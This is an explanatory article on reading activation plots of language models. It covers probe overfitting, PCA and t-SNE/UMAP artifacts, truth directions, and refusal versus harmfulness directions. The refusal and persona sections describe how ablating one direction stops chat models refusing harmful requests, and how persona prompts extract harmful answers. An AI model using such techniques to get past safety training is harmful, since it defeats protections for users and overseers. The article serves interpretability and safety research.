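To look inside a single model, researchers plot one dot per prompt, rather than one per model as in a behavior map. They run two sets of prompts through the model, say 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones, and save each prompt's activation at one layer and one token. In a mid-sized language model, that activation is a list of about 4,096 numbers. Then they choose two directions, plot how far each activation lies along them, and color the dots by set. If the colors form separate clumps, researchers usually conclude in the caption that the model represents the difference between the two sets.

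How much you can conclude from the clumps depends on how the researchers chose the directions. PCA finds directions from the activations alone, while a linear probe, a simple classifier, also uses the colors to find a direction that separates them. Many published figures put a direction fitted to the colors on at least one axis, and such a direction can separate two groups that don't differ at all.

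### How a fitted axis separates noise

Suppose we color 200 prompts by flipping a coin, red for heads and blue for tails. To separate the colors, we look for 4,096 weights $w$ and a constant $b$ that put every red prompt at 1 and every blue prompt at −1:

$$w \cdot x_i + b = y_i, \qquad i = 1, \dots, 200$$

Here $x_i$ is the activation for prompt $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 or −1. These are 200 linear equations in 4,097 unknowns. They have infinitely many solutions if the points are in general position, meaning no three lie on a line, no four on a plane, and so on. The same reasoning works for any coloring of up to $d + 1$ points in $d$ dimensions. *The Blessing and Curse of Dimensionality in Safety Alignment* (Teo, Nguyen and Abdullaev, 2025) cites this limit in its modern form, as the "VC dimension" of a linear rule.

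In 1965 Thomas Cover worked out what happens with more points. Of the $2^n$ ways to color $n$ points in general position, the number that a flat boundary can separate is

$$2\sum_{k=0}^{d}\binom{n-1}{k}$$

On a page, a straight line can separate the two colors in all 8 colorings of three points, but in only 14 of the 16 colorings of four. In $d$ dimensions, a hyperplane can separate exactly half of the colorings of $2(d+1)$ points. For 4,096 dimensions, that is 8,194 prompts. Randomly assigned colors are separable more than 98% of the time with 8,000 prompts, but only about 1% of the time with 8,400. Few of these figures use close to 8,000 prompts.

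Researchers often use a simpler fitted direction, the average activation of one group minus the average of the other. It doesn't try to separate every point, but it also invents a gap. Suppose each coordinate of each activation is an independent draw from a bell curve with variance 1. With $n/2$ prompts in each group, each coordinate of the difference between the averages has variance $4/n$, so the difference has a length of about

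$$2\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

This is also the gap between the two groups on the plot, and the standard deviation within each group stays close to 1. With 200 prompts and 4,096 dimensions, the gap is 9 standard deviations, so the plot appears to show two tight, distant clusters. With 2,000 prompts, the gap is still 2.9 standard deviations.

Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, which shrinks the gap. If nearly all the variance were spread equally over 50 directions, the formula would use 50 instead of 4,096 and give a gap of only 1. The gap shrinks less for a probe fitted to classify every training prompt correctly, because such a probe can use directions in which the activations hardly vary.

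Teo and colleagues derive a bound on how closely a linear rule of limited size can match coin-flip labels, and the bound grows with the same $\sqrt{d/n}$. They take this as a reason that models with wider layers are easier to steer into giving harmful answers. But the bound is about fitting noise, so we can't infer from it whether a real concept has a more effective direction in a wider model.

Researchers can check whether a gap is real by testing the probe on new prompts that weren't used to fit the direction. In the coin-flip example, a new prompt's position along the fitted direction is unrelated to its color, so the probe is right half the time on average, and usually on 40 to 60 of 100 new prompts. Researchers can also shuffle the labels on their real data, fit the direction again and redraw the plot. If the shuffled plot separates the colors as cleanly as the original, the original's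 clean separation isn't evidence that the gap is real.

### Searching for an interesting view

A well-chosen direction can do more to noise than separate two colors. Statisticians have long used projection pursuit, in which a computer searches for a projection that looks interesting, for example because it has two clumps. In 1984, Persi Diaconis and David Freedman gave a reason to search by proving that, under mild conditions, most low-dimensional projections of high-dimensional data look like a bell curve, even if the data have structure. A view with two clumps is therefore unusual, but a search can find one even in noise.

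Peter Bickel, Gil Kur and Boaz Nadler showed in 2018 that projections of pure bell-curve noise don't always look like bell curves. When the number of dimensions is vastly larger than the number of points, some projection comes as close as we like to any distribution we choose. When the two numbers grow in proportion, some shapes become impossible, but many that aren't bell curves remain possible. All projections look like bell curves only when points vastly outnumber dimensions.

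In the equations above for 200 prompts, we can replace the 1s and −1s on the right-hand side with any numbers. Solving once for the horizontal positions and once for the vertical ones gives two directions, and there are enough spare unknowns to make them perpendicular and equally long. So some two-dimensional projection of the 200 activations arranges the dots, up to scale, into a ring, a spiral or the letters of a word.

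PCA is much less prone to this. When colors are assigned by coin flip, the gap between the two groups along any one component is typically about 0.14 standard deviations. A researcher who looks through six components at each of 32 layers might find a gap of 0.4, which is still too small to look like two clusters. A clean split on PCA axes is therefore good evidence that the two sets of prompts produce different activations. It is harder to tell which difference between the prompts causes the split.

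### Variance and use

PCA can also miss a real difference. Suppose activations vary with sentence length (variance 25), topic (variance 9) and truth. True statements lie near 1 on the truth axis and false ones near −1, with little spread, so truth has a variance of about 1, or 3% of the total. A plot of the first two components shows length and topic, with true and false statements completely mixed, even though a threshold at 0 on the truth axis would classify every statement correctly.

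Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found a similar case in a real model. They fitted a direction to Llama 3.1 8B's activations for correct sums, such as 37 + 15 = 52, and incorrect ones. The direction separated the two well, including on new sums, but accounted for only 1.0% of the variance. A single perpendicular direction accounted for 32.6%.

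Overlap between labeled groups on a PCA plot is weak evidence that a model lacks a concept. Teo and colleagues plotted prompts about positive and negative emotions for four models. In the final layer, the prompts formed separate clusters in the two models with more than 3,000 dimensions per activation and overlapped in the two smaller ones. They took the overlap to suggest that the smaller models don't represent emotion linearly. Their linear probes are better evidence. When tested on emotions left out of training, the probes did worse in models with fewer than 2,000 dimensions. Wider models usually also have more parameters, so the comparison doesn't show that width is the cause.

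Sometimes the largest principal components capture a real pattern that is irrelevant to the question being studied. In *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems*, Duraipandian, Boyane and colleagues (2026) studied CODI and COCONUT, two methods that train a small language model to reason through a chain of six activations instead of written words. They ran the models on 8,792 school mathematics problems and applied PCA to all the steps together. In each model, one of the first two components separated early steps from late ones. The average paths for right and wrong answers were nearly identical, so the plot showed how far along the chain a step was but almost nothing about whether the model would answer correctly.

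The information may still be elsewhere in the activations. Every problem goes through the same six steps, so the step number adds a lot of variance, which can hide a difference between right and wrong answers. Running PCA on one step at a time would remove that source of variance. Duraipandian and colleagues found that right answers had slightly longer paths in the full space for both models, although their discussion section gives the opposite result for CODI. They also infer from other projections that COCONUT keeps several lines of reasoning open, while CODI's reasoning converges to two modes and moves between them before reaching an answer. Clusters alone can't establish that the models use these strategies, especially when the plots are organized largely by step.

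A few very large activations can dominate a plot. Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo (2025), in *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*, found that the first token of a text has a far longer activation than later tokens in the middle layers of GPT-2 and LLaMA. If one activation in a text of 1,024 tokens is 100 times as long as the others, it accounts for about 91% of the total squared length. The first component then points toward that token's activation, and the other activations are crowded together in the plot. Ning and colleagues usually leave the first token out or rescale all activations to the same length.

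In 2024, Mingjie Sun and colleagues traced such spikes to a few entries in the activation, some of them 100,000 times larger than typical ones. These values stay almost the same whatever the text, but the model's performance collapses without them. So a direction can dominate PCA and be essential to the model without containing any information about what a prompt means.

### Truth directions

A model might produce a false statement because it has the facts wrong or because something in the prompt or its training favors the falsehood. Alignment researchers would like to tell these cases apart by reading the activations. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, gave Llama 2 models simple statements such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam". In the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions, the activations for true and false statements formed separate groups on the first two principal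 components.

PCA didn't use the labels, so overfitting can't explain the split. But the choice of statements made a split by truth more likely. Within each dataset, the statements shared one topic and one sentence pattern, which left truth as one of the few things that could vary much. The split also depended on which token's activation was plotted. Marks and Tegmark used the full stop. When they used the last word instead, the statements sometimes grouped by that word, so all those ending in "China" sat together whether they were true or not.

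The plots also showed different directions for different datasets. In the 13-billion-parameter model, statements of the form "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y" split in opposite directions, so a probe for one kind would classify the other backwards. In the 70-billion-parameter model, both kinds split along the same direction.

Marks and Tegmark then tested the directions on new material. For the two larger models, probes fitted only to number comparisons were more than 95% accurate at classifying statements about what Spanish words mean in English. They also checked whether the probes were just detecting likely text. In negated statements, likely text can be false. After "The city of Paris is not in", for example, "France" is the country the model gives the highest probability. Probes fitted to likely and unlikely text did worse than chance on datasets of this kind, so the truth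 probes had detected something other than likelihood.

Transfer shows that a direction carries information, but not that the model uses it. To test that, they added the direction to the activations for false statements, subtracted it from those for true ones, and looked at whether the model changed its verdict. On their scale, 0 means no effect, and 1 means that the model labels a false statement true as confidently as it does a real truth, or the reverse. Some results for the 13-billion-parameter model, tested on Spanish words, were:

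| Direction fitted to | Method | False to true | True to false |
|---|---|---|---|
| City statements | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| City statements | Difference of averages | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference of averages | 0.70 | 0.54 |

The first two rows come from probes that classified the Spanish statements about equally well. Plots along their directions might look equally clean, yet one direction changes the model's answers far more. Marks and Tegmark attribute this difference to logistic regression tilting its direction to avoid interference from other features that overlap with truth. In their account, the tilt improves classification but moves the direction away from the one the model uses.

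The direction in the last row came from text with no truth value, and its probe was poor at telling true from false in general, but adding it still changed many verdicts. This may be because likelihood and truth have a correlation of 0.95 among the Spanish statements. An intervention on one dataset can't separate two properties that nearly always occur together in that dataset, so it isn't conclusive evidence of what a direction represents.

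Later tests have mostly narrowed the claim. Poulis and colleagues fitted probes at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B and scored them by the probability that a true statement ranks above a false one, so 0.5 is chance and 0 means every false statement ranks above every true one. In layers 4 to 10, a probe fitted to plain city statements was almost perfect on new ones but scored close to 0 on negated ones, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". In the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on both. A plot from an early layer would have shown two clean clusters separated by something other than truth.

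Probes fitted to plain city statements failed on harder statements that required the model to count, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five names. A probe fitted to this counting task scored 0.82 on new examples, but one fitted to an easier version with two cities scored 0.57 on the five-city version. The score dropped as soon as the list had three cities, when checking each city against the claim was no longer enough. Longer lists also make the sentences longer, so counting may not be the only cause.

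Poulis and colleagues also drew the usual picture, with the fitted direction on the horizontal axis and the remaining direction of greatest variance on the vertical axis. True and false dots were mixed for the hardest tasks. Cover's argument contradicts their claim that this view is by definition the one that best separates the two groups. No task had more than 2,000 statements, and the space has 4,096 dimensions, so unless the activations are unusually degenerate, some other direction separates the two groups perfectly. That direction would be useless on new statements, and their probe presumably missed it because they used weight decay and a limited number of training steps. The evidence that the hard tasks are hard therefore comes from the scores on new statements.

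The same argument applies to another common measure, the angle between fitted directions. When Poulis and colleagues put the question "Is the following correct?" before statements about cities, the truth direction they fitted was almost perpendicular to the one fitted without the question. When there are fewer statements than dimensions, very different directions can classify the same data, so a large angle doesn't necessarily mean that the model represents truth differently. The probes fitted without the question also lost much of their accuracy at some layers when it was added, which is better evidence of a difference.

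Other findings are also mixed. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) finds that probes fitted to simple statements transfer well to logical variations and short question answering, but only in more capable models, and it leaves open whether the models use those directions. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) cites evaluations in which paraphrases and typos disrupted truth probes. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) proposes that a model has some truth directions that work across many domains and others that work in only one, which would reconcile these findings. Fitting a probe to many datasets at once can recover the general directions even where transfer between pairs of datasets fails.

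*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) also offers a plausible explanation of why such directions would form. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on text in which true statements tended to appear near other true ones, and false statements near other false ones. The model first memorized individual facts. Much later, it began to separate true statements from false ones along one direction, which helped it predict what came next.

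For short, uncontroversial statements, Marks and Tegmark's pictures have held up better than most in this field, because transfer and intervention tests both supported them. The pictures don't show that a model has a single direction for truth that would expose its lies. Marks and Tegmark note that they can't distinguish "true" from "commonly believed" using such simple statements.

### Harmful requests and refusals

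Unlike the city statements, harmful and harmless prompts also get different kinds of responses, because a well-behaved chat model refuses the harmful requests and answers the harmless ones. The clusters in a picture of these prompts could therefore reflect either whether the request is harmful or how the model is about to respond.

In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues showed that a direction taken from such prompts has a strong effect on behavior. They computed the difference between the average activations for the two sets, scaled it to a unit vector $r$, and removed it from every activation $x$:

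$$x \leftarrow x - (x \cdot r)\, r$$

Removing a single direction from the activations of 13 open chat models, an operation called ablation, largely stopped them from refusing harmful requests. Adding the direction made them refuse harmless ones. These results would be the same whether the direction represented refusal or, as many people assumed, harmfulness.

The next year Zhao, Huang and colleagues, in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, used a model's mistakes to separate the two. They collected harmful requests that a model had answered and harmless ones that it had refused, then checked which of the usual clusters these fell into. The answer depended on the token:

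| Request | At the request's last token, closest to | At the prompt's last token, closest to |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but answered | Harmful requests | Answered requests |
| Harmless but refused | Harmless requests | Refused requests |

The prompt's last token comes slightly after the request's, because the chat format adds a marker to end the user's turn. For ordinary prompts, plots at both positions show the same two neat clusters, and a reader can't tell from the plots that one groups prompts by harm and the other by refusal.

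They then took one direction from each position. The slides for the work give the cosine between the two as only about 0.1 for Llama 2, or an angle of 84 degrees. That cosine is still about eight times the average magnitude for random directions in 4,096 dimensions. The angle is limited evidence, since a model could represent the same thing along different directions at different tokens.

Adding either direction to a harmless request made the models refuse it, so that test also couldn't distinguish the two directions. Zhao and colleagues therefore built a test in which the directions should have opposite effects. After each request, they asked the model whether the request could cause harm, with "Certainly" or "No" as the possible answers. For a harmless request such as making a cake, adding the harm direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally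 left it at "No". They conclude that the refusal direction doesn't change the model's judgment of harm.

A reader of the LessWrong summary, *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, pointed out that answering "No" to a question isn't a refusal. The researchers replied that the refusal direction may be shallow and mainly encourage words like "No" and "Sorry". If so, the test doesn't quite support their conclusion. A push toward the word "No" would keep the answer to a harmless request at "No" whatever the model judged. It would also change the answer to a harmful request from "Certainly" to "No", and the researchers' slides show that adding the refusal direction does this. The test is good evidence that the two directions do different things, but weaker evidence about how adding the refusal direction affects the model's judgment.

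Zhao and colleagues used the harm direction to detect harmful requests, classifying each request by the nearer cluster at its last token. This method caught 75% of requests that used persuasion to get past the safety training of the model Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect harmful content. They also report that directions for harm vary more across types of risk than directions for refusal do, so a single "harm axis" on a plot may fit some risks poorly.

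Some of this structure may exist before safety training. *Harmfulness directions in OLMo*, an exploratory forum post, took directions from different points in one model's training and used them to steer the finished chat model. Directions from late in the initial training modestly changed the model's behavior as expected, and directions from the later chat training had a much stronger effect.

### Persona space and the Assistant Axis

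Lu and colleagues start with PCA for their persona maps and then switch to a fitted direction. Each dot is a model's average activation while playing one of the 275 characters, taken over up to 1,200 answers that a second model judged to be in character. A character that a model played fully in some answers and only partly in others has two averages, so each map has between 377 and 463 dots.

The first component ran from characters such as bards and ghosts to evaluators, reviewers and consultants. It ordered the characters very similarly in all three models, with correlations above 0.92. But Gemma's third component had almost nothing in common with the other two models', so the horizontal axis of such a map is more trustworthy than the rest.

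The default assistant was not one of the characters used in the PCA. When Lu and colleagues added it afterwards, it landed near the end of the first component, 3% of the way in from the most extreme character, and somewhere in the middle on the next nine. Because the assistant did not influence the choice of axes, its position is better evidence than a split between groups that did. A language model wrote the list of characters, and a list with fewer supernatural characters and more ordinary professions might have produced a different first component. However, a separate map built from 240 traits, such as "methodical" and "flippant", had a similar first component.

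Lu and colleagues define the Assistant Axis as the default assistant's average activation minus the average over characters. Because the axis is fitted to this difference, the assistant is bound to sit far from the average character along it. At the middle layer, the axis had a cosine similarity above 0.71 with the first principal component, so it resembles a direction that PCA found without labels.

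Moving activations along the axis changed the models' behavior. Pushing them away from the assistant end made the models' output more often identify them as the person they were playing, and Qwen's output included a birthplace and years of experience for itself. Pushing further made Llama and Gemma produce mystical, theatrical prose. Pushing toward the assistant end made the models less likely to comply with prompts that used a persona to extract harmful answers. Without this push, those prompts succeeded between 65% and 89% of the time.

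For practical use, they left activations alone unless they strayed too far from the assistant end. If $v$ is the axis as a unit vector and $\tau$ is the lowest allowed position along it, the rule for each activation $h$ is

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(h \cdot v - \tau,\; 0)$$

With $\tau = 5$, the rule raises an activation at 3 to 5 and leaves one at 7 unchanged. Applying it at 8 of Qwen's layers or 16 of Llama's cut harmful answers to the persona prompts by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on four tests of ability. Lu and colleagues chose the layers and the threshold by comparing results on the same kinds of prompts, so the benefit might be smaller on new ones.

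A model's position on the axis is a much rougher guide to what it will do next. Lu and colleagues had Qwen play a character for one turn and then asked it a harmful question. Its position in the first turn correlated with the rate of harmful answers in the second at 0.39 to 0.52. Even at 0.52, the typical error in predicting the rate from the position is 85% of the rate's overall spread. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. The axis therefore seems to measure distance from the usual persona, which makes harm possible, rather than harm itself.

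Lu and colleagues also doubt that one straight direction captures the whole assistant persona. Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, show what can go wrong when a property follows a curve. They gave a small Llama model long lists of numbers drawn from a bell curve, and the model learned to predict numbers with the same average and spread. As the average went from 300 to 700, the activations moved along an arc. Moving the activations in a straight line from 300 halfway toward 700 took them off the arc, and the model's predictions centered on 500 but were far too spread out. Following the arc kept the spread much closer to the original. A probe fitted to tell averages of 300 and 350 apart also became less accurate farther along the curve. An axis on a plot can therefore show correctly which way a property increases but still be a poor guide to changing it.

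### Interpretability illusions

Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues introduced the term "interpretability illusion" in a 2021 study of the language model BERT. They looked at the sentences that most strongly activated a neuron, or a direction made from several neurons. Within one collection of text, these sentences often shared an obvious theme, but the same neuron or direction could have a different theme in another collection. Each collection covered only a narrow range of possible sentences, so the apparent meaning of a direction was partly a property of the text. The early-layer truth probes that reversed on negated statements are a later example of this problem.

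Even a projection that preserves a model's behavior on the prompts in the plot may leave out components that affect its behavior on other inputs. In 2023, Dan Friedman and colleagues trained small transformers on tasks such as matching brackets, then simplified the models' activations, for instance by keeping only the leading components. The simplified models behaved much like the originals on familiar data, but less so on new kinds of input, such as more deeply nested brackets.

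Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda showed, also in 2023, that interventions can create an illusion of their own, even though they seem to be what both problems require. For example, an activation might consist of two numbers. The first is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and the second is always 0, so true statements are at (1, 0) and false ones at (−1, 0). The rest of the network reads only the second number.

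A plot along the diagonal direction separates true statements from false ones perfectly. To intervene, we give a false statement the diagonal position of a true one by adding (1, 1), which moves it to (0, 1). The second number is now 1, so the network's output changes. The diagonal passes both the visual test and the intervention test, although the network never uses its information about truth. One way to catch the mistake is to exchange either number by itself between true and false statements, which leaves the output unchanged.

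Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that this definition of an illusion is too broad, because it also covers some explanations that everyone would accept. They also argued that the practical examples resulted largely from how Makelov and colleagues had trained and tested their directions. The two sides disagree about how often the problem occurs, but the two-number example shows that it can occur, and the risk is greatest when researchers fit a direction specifically to have an effect.

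Another control is to repeat the analysis on an untrained network. Thomas Heap and colleagues did this in 2025 with sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into thousands of directions, many of which seem to have a clear meaning. Directions from transformers with random weights scored about as well on standard measures of interpretability as those from trained ones. A random network's activations still contain information about which words are in its input, and that can be enough to produce directions with recognizable themes.

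This control matters more for some of the pictures above than for others. Harmful and harmless requests usually contain different words, so a random network could well place them in separate clusters, and the clusters alone don't show that a model has learned what harm is. Statements such as "Denver is in Vietnam" are different if each city and country appears equally often in true and false statements. Individual words then don't indicate whether a statement is true, and a random network has no information about where cities are, so a split that holds up for new cities has to come from something the model learned.

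## Cluster maps made with t-SNE and UMAP

The axes of a t-SNE or UMAP map have no fixed meaning, unlike those of a projection, which are directions in the original space. Both algorithms are designed mainly to keep neighboring points together, and they often produce well-separated clusters, which researchers color by topic, cell type or kind of word. Many of the measurements below come from maps of cells, because biologists have argued for years about what these clusters prove. Each dot on those maps is a cell, and its coordinates in the original space are the activities of its genes.

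### How t-SNE places the dots

In *Visualizing Data using t-SNE* (2008), van der Maaten and Hinton start by turning distances into probabilities. Imagine drawing one neighbor for point $i$ at random, with closer points more likely. The probability of drawing point $j$ is

$$p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp(-\lVert x_i - x_j\rVert^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k \ne i} \exp(-\lVert x_i - x_k\rVert^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)}$$

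The width $\sigma_i$ controls how quickly the probability of drawing another point falls with distance, and each point has its own width. The user chooses a perplexity, which is roughly the number of neighbors each point should have and usually lies between 5 and 50. The algorithm adjusts each $\sigma_i$ until $2^H$ equals the perplexity, where $H$ is the entropy of the probabilities in bits. If the other points are at distances 1, 2 and 3 and $\sigma_i = 1$, the probabilities are 0.81, 0.18 and 0.01. The perplexity is then 1.7, compared with 3 if all three points were equally likely. t-SNE combines the two directions into one number per pair, $p_{ij} = (p_{j|i} + p_{i|j})/2n$.

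Next it computes matching numbers for the dots $y_i$ on the page, using a different curve:

$$q_{ij} = \frac{(1 + \lVert y_i - y_j\rVert^2)^{-1}}{\sum_{k \ne l} (1 + \lVert y_k - y_l\rVert^2)^{-1}}$$

Finally, it moves the dots step by step to reduce the mismatch

$$C = \sum_{i \ne j} p_{ij} \log \frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}$$

Each pair of dots behaves as if a spring joined them. The spring pulls if the dots are too far apart for their $p_{ij}$ and pushes if they are too close. Because $p_{ij}$ multiplies the logarithm in the loss, separating two true neighbors raises the loss much more than placing together two points that are far apart in the original data.

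The second curve has a heavier tail than the first, meaning that it falls more slowly with distance. Van der Maaten and Hinton chose it because a page has too little room. In ten dimensions, the volume within a radius $r$ grows as $r^{10}$, but on a page the area grows only as $r^2$, so points at a moderate distance don't fit where they should. With the heavier tail, they can sit farther out. We can see how much farther by ignoring the sums in the denominators, setting $\sigma_i = 1$, and finding the page distance $d$ that matches an original distance $r$:

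$$\frac{1}{1 + d^2} = e^{-r^2/2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad d = \sqrt{e^{r^2/2} - 1}$$

The formula turns original distances of 1, 2, 3 and 4 into map distances of 0.8, 2.5, 9.4 and 55. Real maps don't follow it exactly, because each dot's position is a compromise among many pairs, but it explains why t-SNE tends to leave wide gaps.

### What UMAP changes

McInnes, Healy and Melville (2018), in *UMAP*, derive their algorithm from topology, but the computation is similar. UMAP links each point only to its $k$ nearest neighbors and gives each link a weight

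$$w_{j|i} = \exp\left(-\frac{d_{ij} - \rho_i}{\sigma_i}\right)$$

where $d_{ij}$ is the distance and $\rho_i$ is the distance from point $i$ to its nearest neighbor. The nearest neighbor therefore always has weight 1, even if it is very far away. If the two directions of a link have weights $a$ and $b$, the combined weight is $a + b - ab$. UMAP then compares the combined weights $w_{ij}$ with similarities $v_{ij}$ on the page, which again come from a heavy-tailed curve, and reduces

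$$\sum_{i \ne j} \left[ w_{ij} \log\frac{w_{ij}}{v_{ij}} + (1 - w_{ij}) \log\frac{1 - w_{ij}}{1 - v_{ij}} \right]$$

The first term pulls neighbors together and the second pushes other points apart. Pushing apart every pair would be slow, so the software samples only a few non-neighbors at each step, a shortcut called negative sampling. *Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection (UMAP) and its Variants* (Ghojogh, Ghodsi and Karray, 2021) describes this shortcut and several later versions of the algorithm.

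### Why size, gaps and density are unreliable

Suppose one cluster is an exact copy of another but ten times as wide. If every point's neighbors lie in its own cluster, each $\sigma_i$ in the wide cluster is also ten times as large, and the factor cancels. The two clusters then have the same neighbor probabilities and take up about the same area on the page. A cluster's area on the map mostly reflects how many points it has, and its density there is a poor guide to how tightly the points were packed in the original data. McInnes and colleagues built this into UMAP deliberately by defining distance separately around each point, so that the data count as evenly spread. A variant called densMAP is designed to restore the differences in density.

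The gaps between islands are also unreliable. Once two clusters are well separated, $p_{ij}$ is practically zero for any pair of points with one in each cluster, whether the clusters are 10 or 100 widths apart, so their arrangement on the map depends heavily on where the dots started. Coda, Arias-Castro and Mishne (2025), in *Cluster and then Embed*, point out that when t-SNE starts from random positions, the relative positions of the clusters formed in its first stage are meaningless. That stage temporarily strengthens the attraction between neighbors, and running it too long can produce false clusters in weakly clustered data. They also generated ten clusters in ten dimensions, with every pair of clusters equally far apart. On the t-SNE map, some clusters formed a ring around the others, so some pairs appeared close together and others far apart. Starting t-SNE from a PCA plot can preserve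 more of the broad layout.

The neighbor setting (perplexity in t-SNE, $k$ in UMAP) also changes the picture. A low value can break one group into fragments, and a high value can merge groups. Chari and Pachter compared mouse embryo cells grown inside and outside the uterus. At some settings, a population of cells seemed to exist in only one condition, and at others the difference disappeared. At some settings, UMAP also split a rolled-up sheet of points into separate clusters.

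When expected clusters are missing from a map, either the neighbor links never contained them or the layout lost them. In *Why Can't I See My Clusters?*, Van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich (2025) distinguish these cases by examining the links before the layout step. Their precision score is the share of a point's link weight that goes to points with the same label, and their recall score measures how much of its own group the point is linked to. Using more neighbors tends to raise recall and lower precision. If the links already mix the labels, the layout step can't be expected to separate them.

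### Clusters from almost nothing

The title of *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025), by Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, refers to the fact that adding the same constant $c$ to every squared distance leaves the map unchanged. The formula for $p_{j|i}$ gains a factor of $e^{-c/2\sigma_i^2}$ in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so the factor cancels and the probabilities stay the same.

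Take two groups in which points of the same group are 1 apart and points of different groups are 3 apart. A common measure of separation is the silhouette score. For each point, let $a$ be its average distance to its own group and $b$ its average distance to the nearest other group. The score is

$$\frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

averaged over all points. Here it is (3 − 1)/3, or 0.67. Now add 1,000 to every squared distance, which turns 1 and 9 into 1,001 and 1,009. The distances become 31.64 and 31.76, and the silhouette score drops to 0.004. The points are now almost equidistant, yet t-SNE can draw exactly the same two islands.

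Bergam and colleagues prove that for every clustered dataset, there are others with arbitrarily weak cluster separation that produce the same t-SNE map. They built one from measurements of 2,638 blood cells, and its map was nearly indistinguishable from the original's. The maps match at every perplexity, so trying many settings wouldn't reveal the difference. Reducing the data with PCA first, as many researchers do, breaks the exact match, but the problem largely remained in their tests.

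Their theorem on small perturbations follows from the same trick. For any two maps that t-SNE can produce, however different, and any tolerance, however small, there are two datasets that produce those maps and whose squared distances agree to within that tolerance. In a demonstration with 200 equidistant points, changing the squared distances by at most 1% gave strikingly different maps.

A little noise can't always turn one map into another. The perturbations are small compared with the distances but not with the differences between distances, which are all that t-SNE uses. In the example above, 1,001 and 1,009 differ by 0.8%, so an error of that size could erase the groups. An error of the same percentage could not erase them in the original version, where the squared distances were 1 and 9.

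The property can also help t-SNE find real groups in noisy data. Independent noise in thousands of dimensions makes all the points almost equidistant by adding nearly the same amount to every squared distance, and t-SNE ignores that amount. An impostor also keeps the order of all the distances, so each point has the same nearest neighbors as in the original data. The proof therefore casts much more doubt on claims about how distinct two clusters are than on claims about which points belong together.

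### Hidden clusters and misplaced outliers

t-SNE can also hide clusters that exist. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two bell-curve clusters in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE separated them clearly. When they added a single point at the average of all the others, the two clusters disappeared from the plot. In so many dimensions, two points in the same cluster are about 1.4 times as far from each other as either is from the center. The added point therefore became the nearest neighbor of most of the others and received much of the probability that t-SNE assigns to each point's neighbors. A PCA plot of the same 401 points barely changed. UMAP was less sensitive to one added point, but several could still change its clusters considerably. A researcher could accidentally cause a similar problem by plotting an average activation among the individual ones.

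t-SNE hides distant outliers. The formula for $p_{ij}$ guarantees every point a minimum share of the total probability, so even a point far from all the others in the data is drawn near some of them. Bergam and colleagues prove that with many points, the gap between a lone dot and the rest can't exceed about 3.3 times the width of the rest (or 3.3 units, if the rest is less than one unit wide). In practice, the gap was rarely more than 0.2 times the width. On a sample of 5,050 financial records, 50 of them fraudulent, t-SNE mixed the frauds in with the others, while PCA kept most of them apart. UMAP tended to place outliers even deeper inside clusters. Neither t-SNE nor UMAP is a good way to look for a few abnormal activations among thousands of ordinary ones.

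### Scoring a map

One simple quality score is neighbor recall: the share of each point's $k$ nearest neighbors in the data that are also among its $k$ nearest on the page. Another is trustworthiness, which penalizes false neighbors according to how far away they really were:

$$T = 1 - \frac{2}{nk(2n - 3k - 1)} \sum_{i} \sum_{j \in U_i} (r_{ij} - k)$$

$U_i$ contains the points that are among the $k$ nearest to $i$ on the page but not among the $k$ nearest in the data, and $r_{ij}$ is the true rank of $j$ among the neighbors of $i$. Continuity uses the same formula with page and data exchanged, so it penalizes true neighbors that the map has separated.

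For example, a ring of six evenly spaced beads can be cut between beads 6 and 1 and laid out as a straight line. With $k = 2$, beads 2 to 5 keep both neighbors. Bead 1 loses neighbor 6 and gains 3, while bead 6 loses 1 and gains 4, so recall is 10 out of 12, or 83%. On the ring, bead 3 is tied for third-nearest to bead 1, so each false neighbor adds only 1 to the trustworthiness sum. The factor in front of the sum is 1/30, which makes trustworthiness 1 − 2/30 = 0.93. On the line, bead 6 is fifth-nearest to bead 1, so each lost neighbor adds 3 to the continuity sum, and continuity is lower, at 1 − 6/30 = 0.80.

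Chari and Pachter compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbors in the original data with its 30 nearest neighbors on the map, across several datasets. The average mismatch was consistently above 0.7 on a scale where 1 means no overlap, which corresponds to at most about 14 shared neighbors out of 30. Some of this mismatch arose before the maps were made, when they reduced the data to 50 dimensions with PCA. The maps also did a poor job of preserving which cell types were nearer to each other and which were farther apart. If we rank the other types by their distance from a given type, the ranking on the map had a correlation of at most 0.4 with the ranking in the data.

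To make the point memorable, they trained a network to arrange cells in the shape of an elephant. On two measures based on distances between and within cell types, the elephant did about as well as t-SNE and UMAP. Lause and colleagues reproduced that result but objected to the measures, since neither algorithm tries to preserve distances. They scored the same pictures on ten nearest neighbors instead:

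| Picture | Neighbor recall | Neighbors of the same cell type |
|---|---|---|
| t-SNE and UMAP | 15% to 40% | over 90% |
| Elephant and two-dimensional PCA | under 5% | under 62% |

A map can have both low recall and high accuracy. If 1,000 cells of one type were placed at random within the same cluster, every neighbor would have the right type, but only about 1% would be true nearest neighbors.

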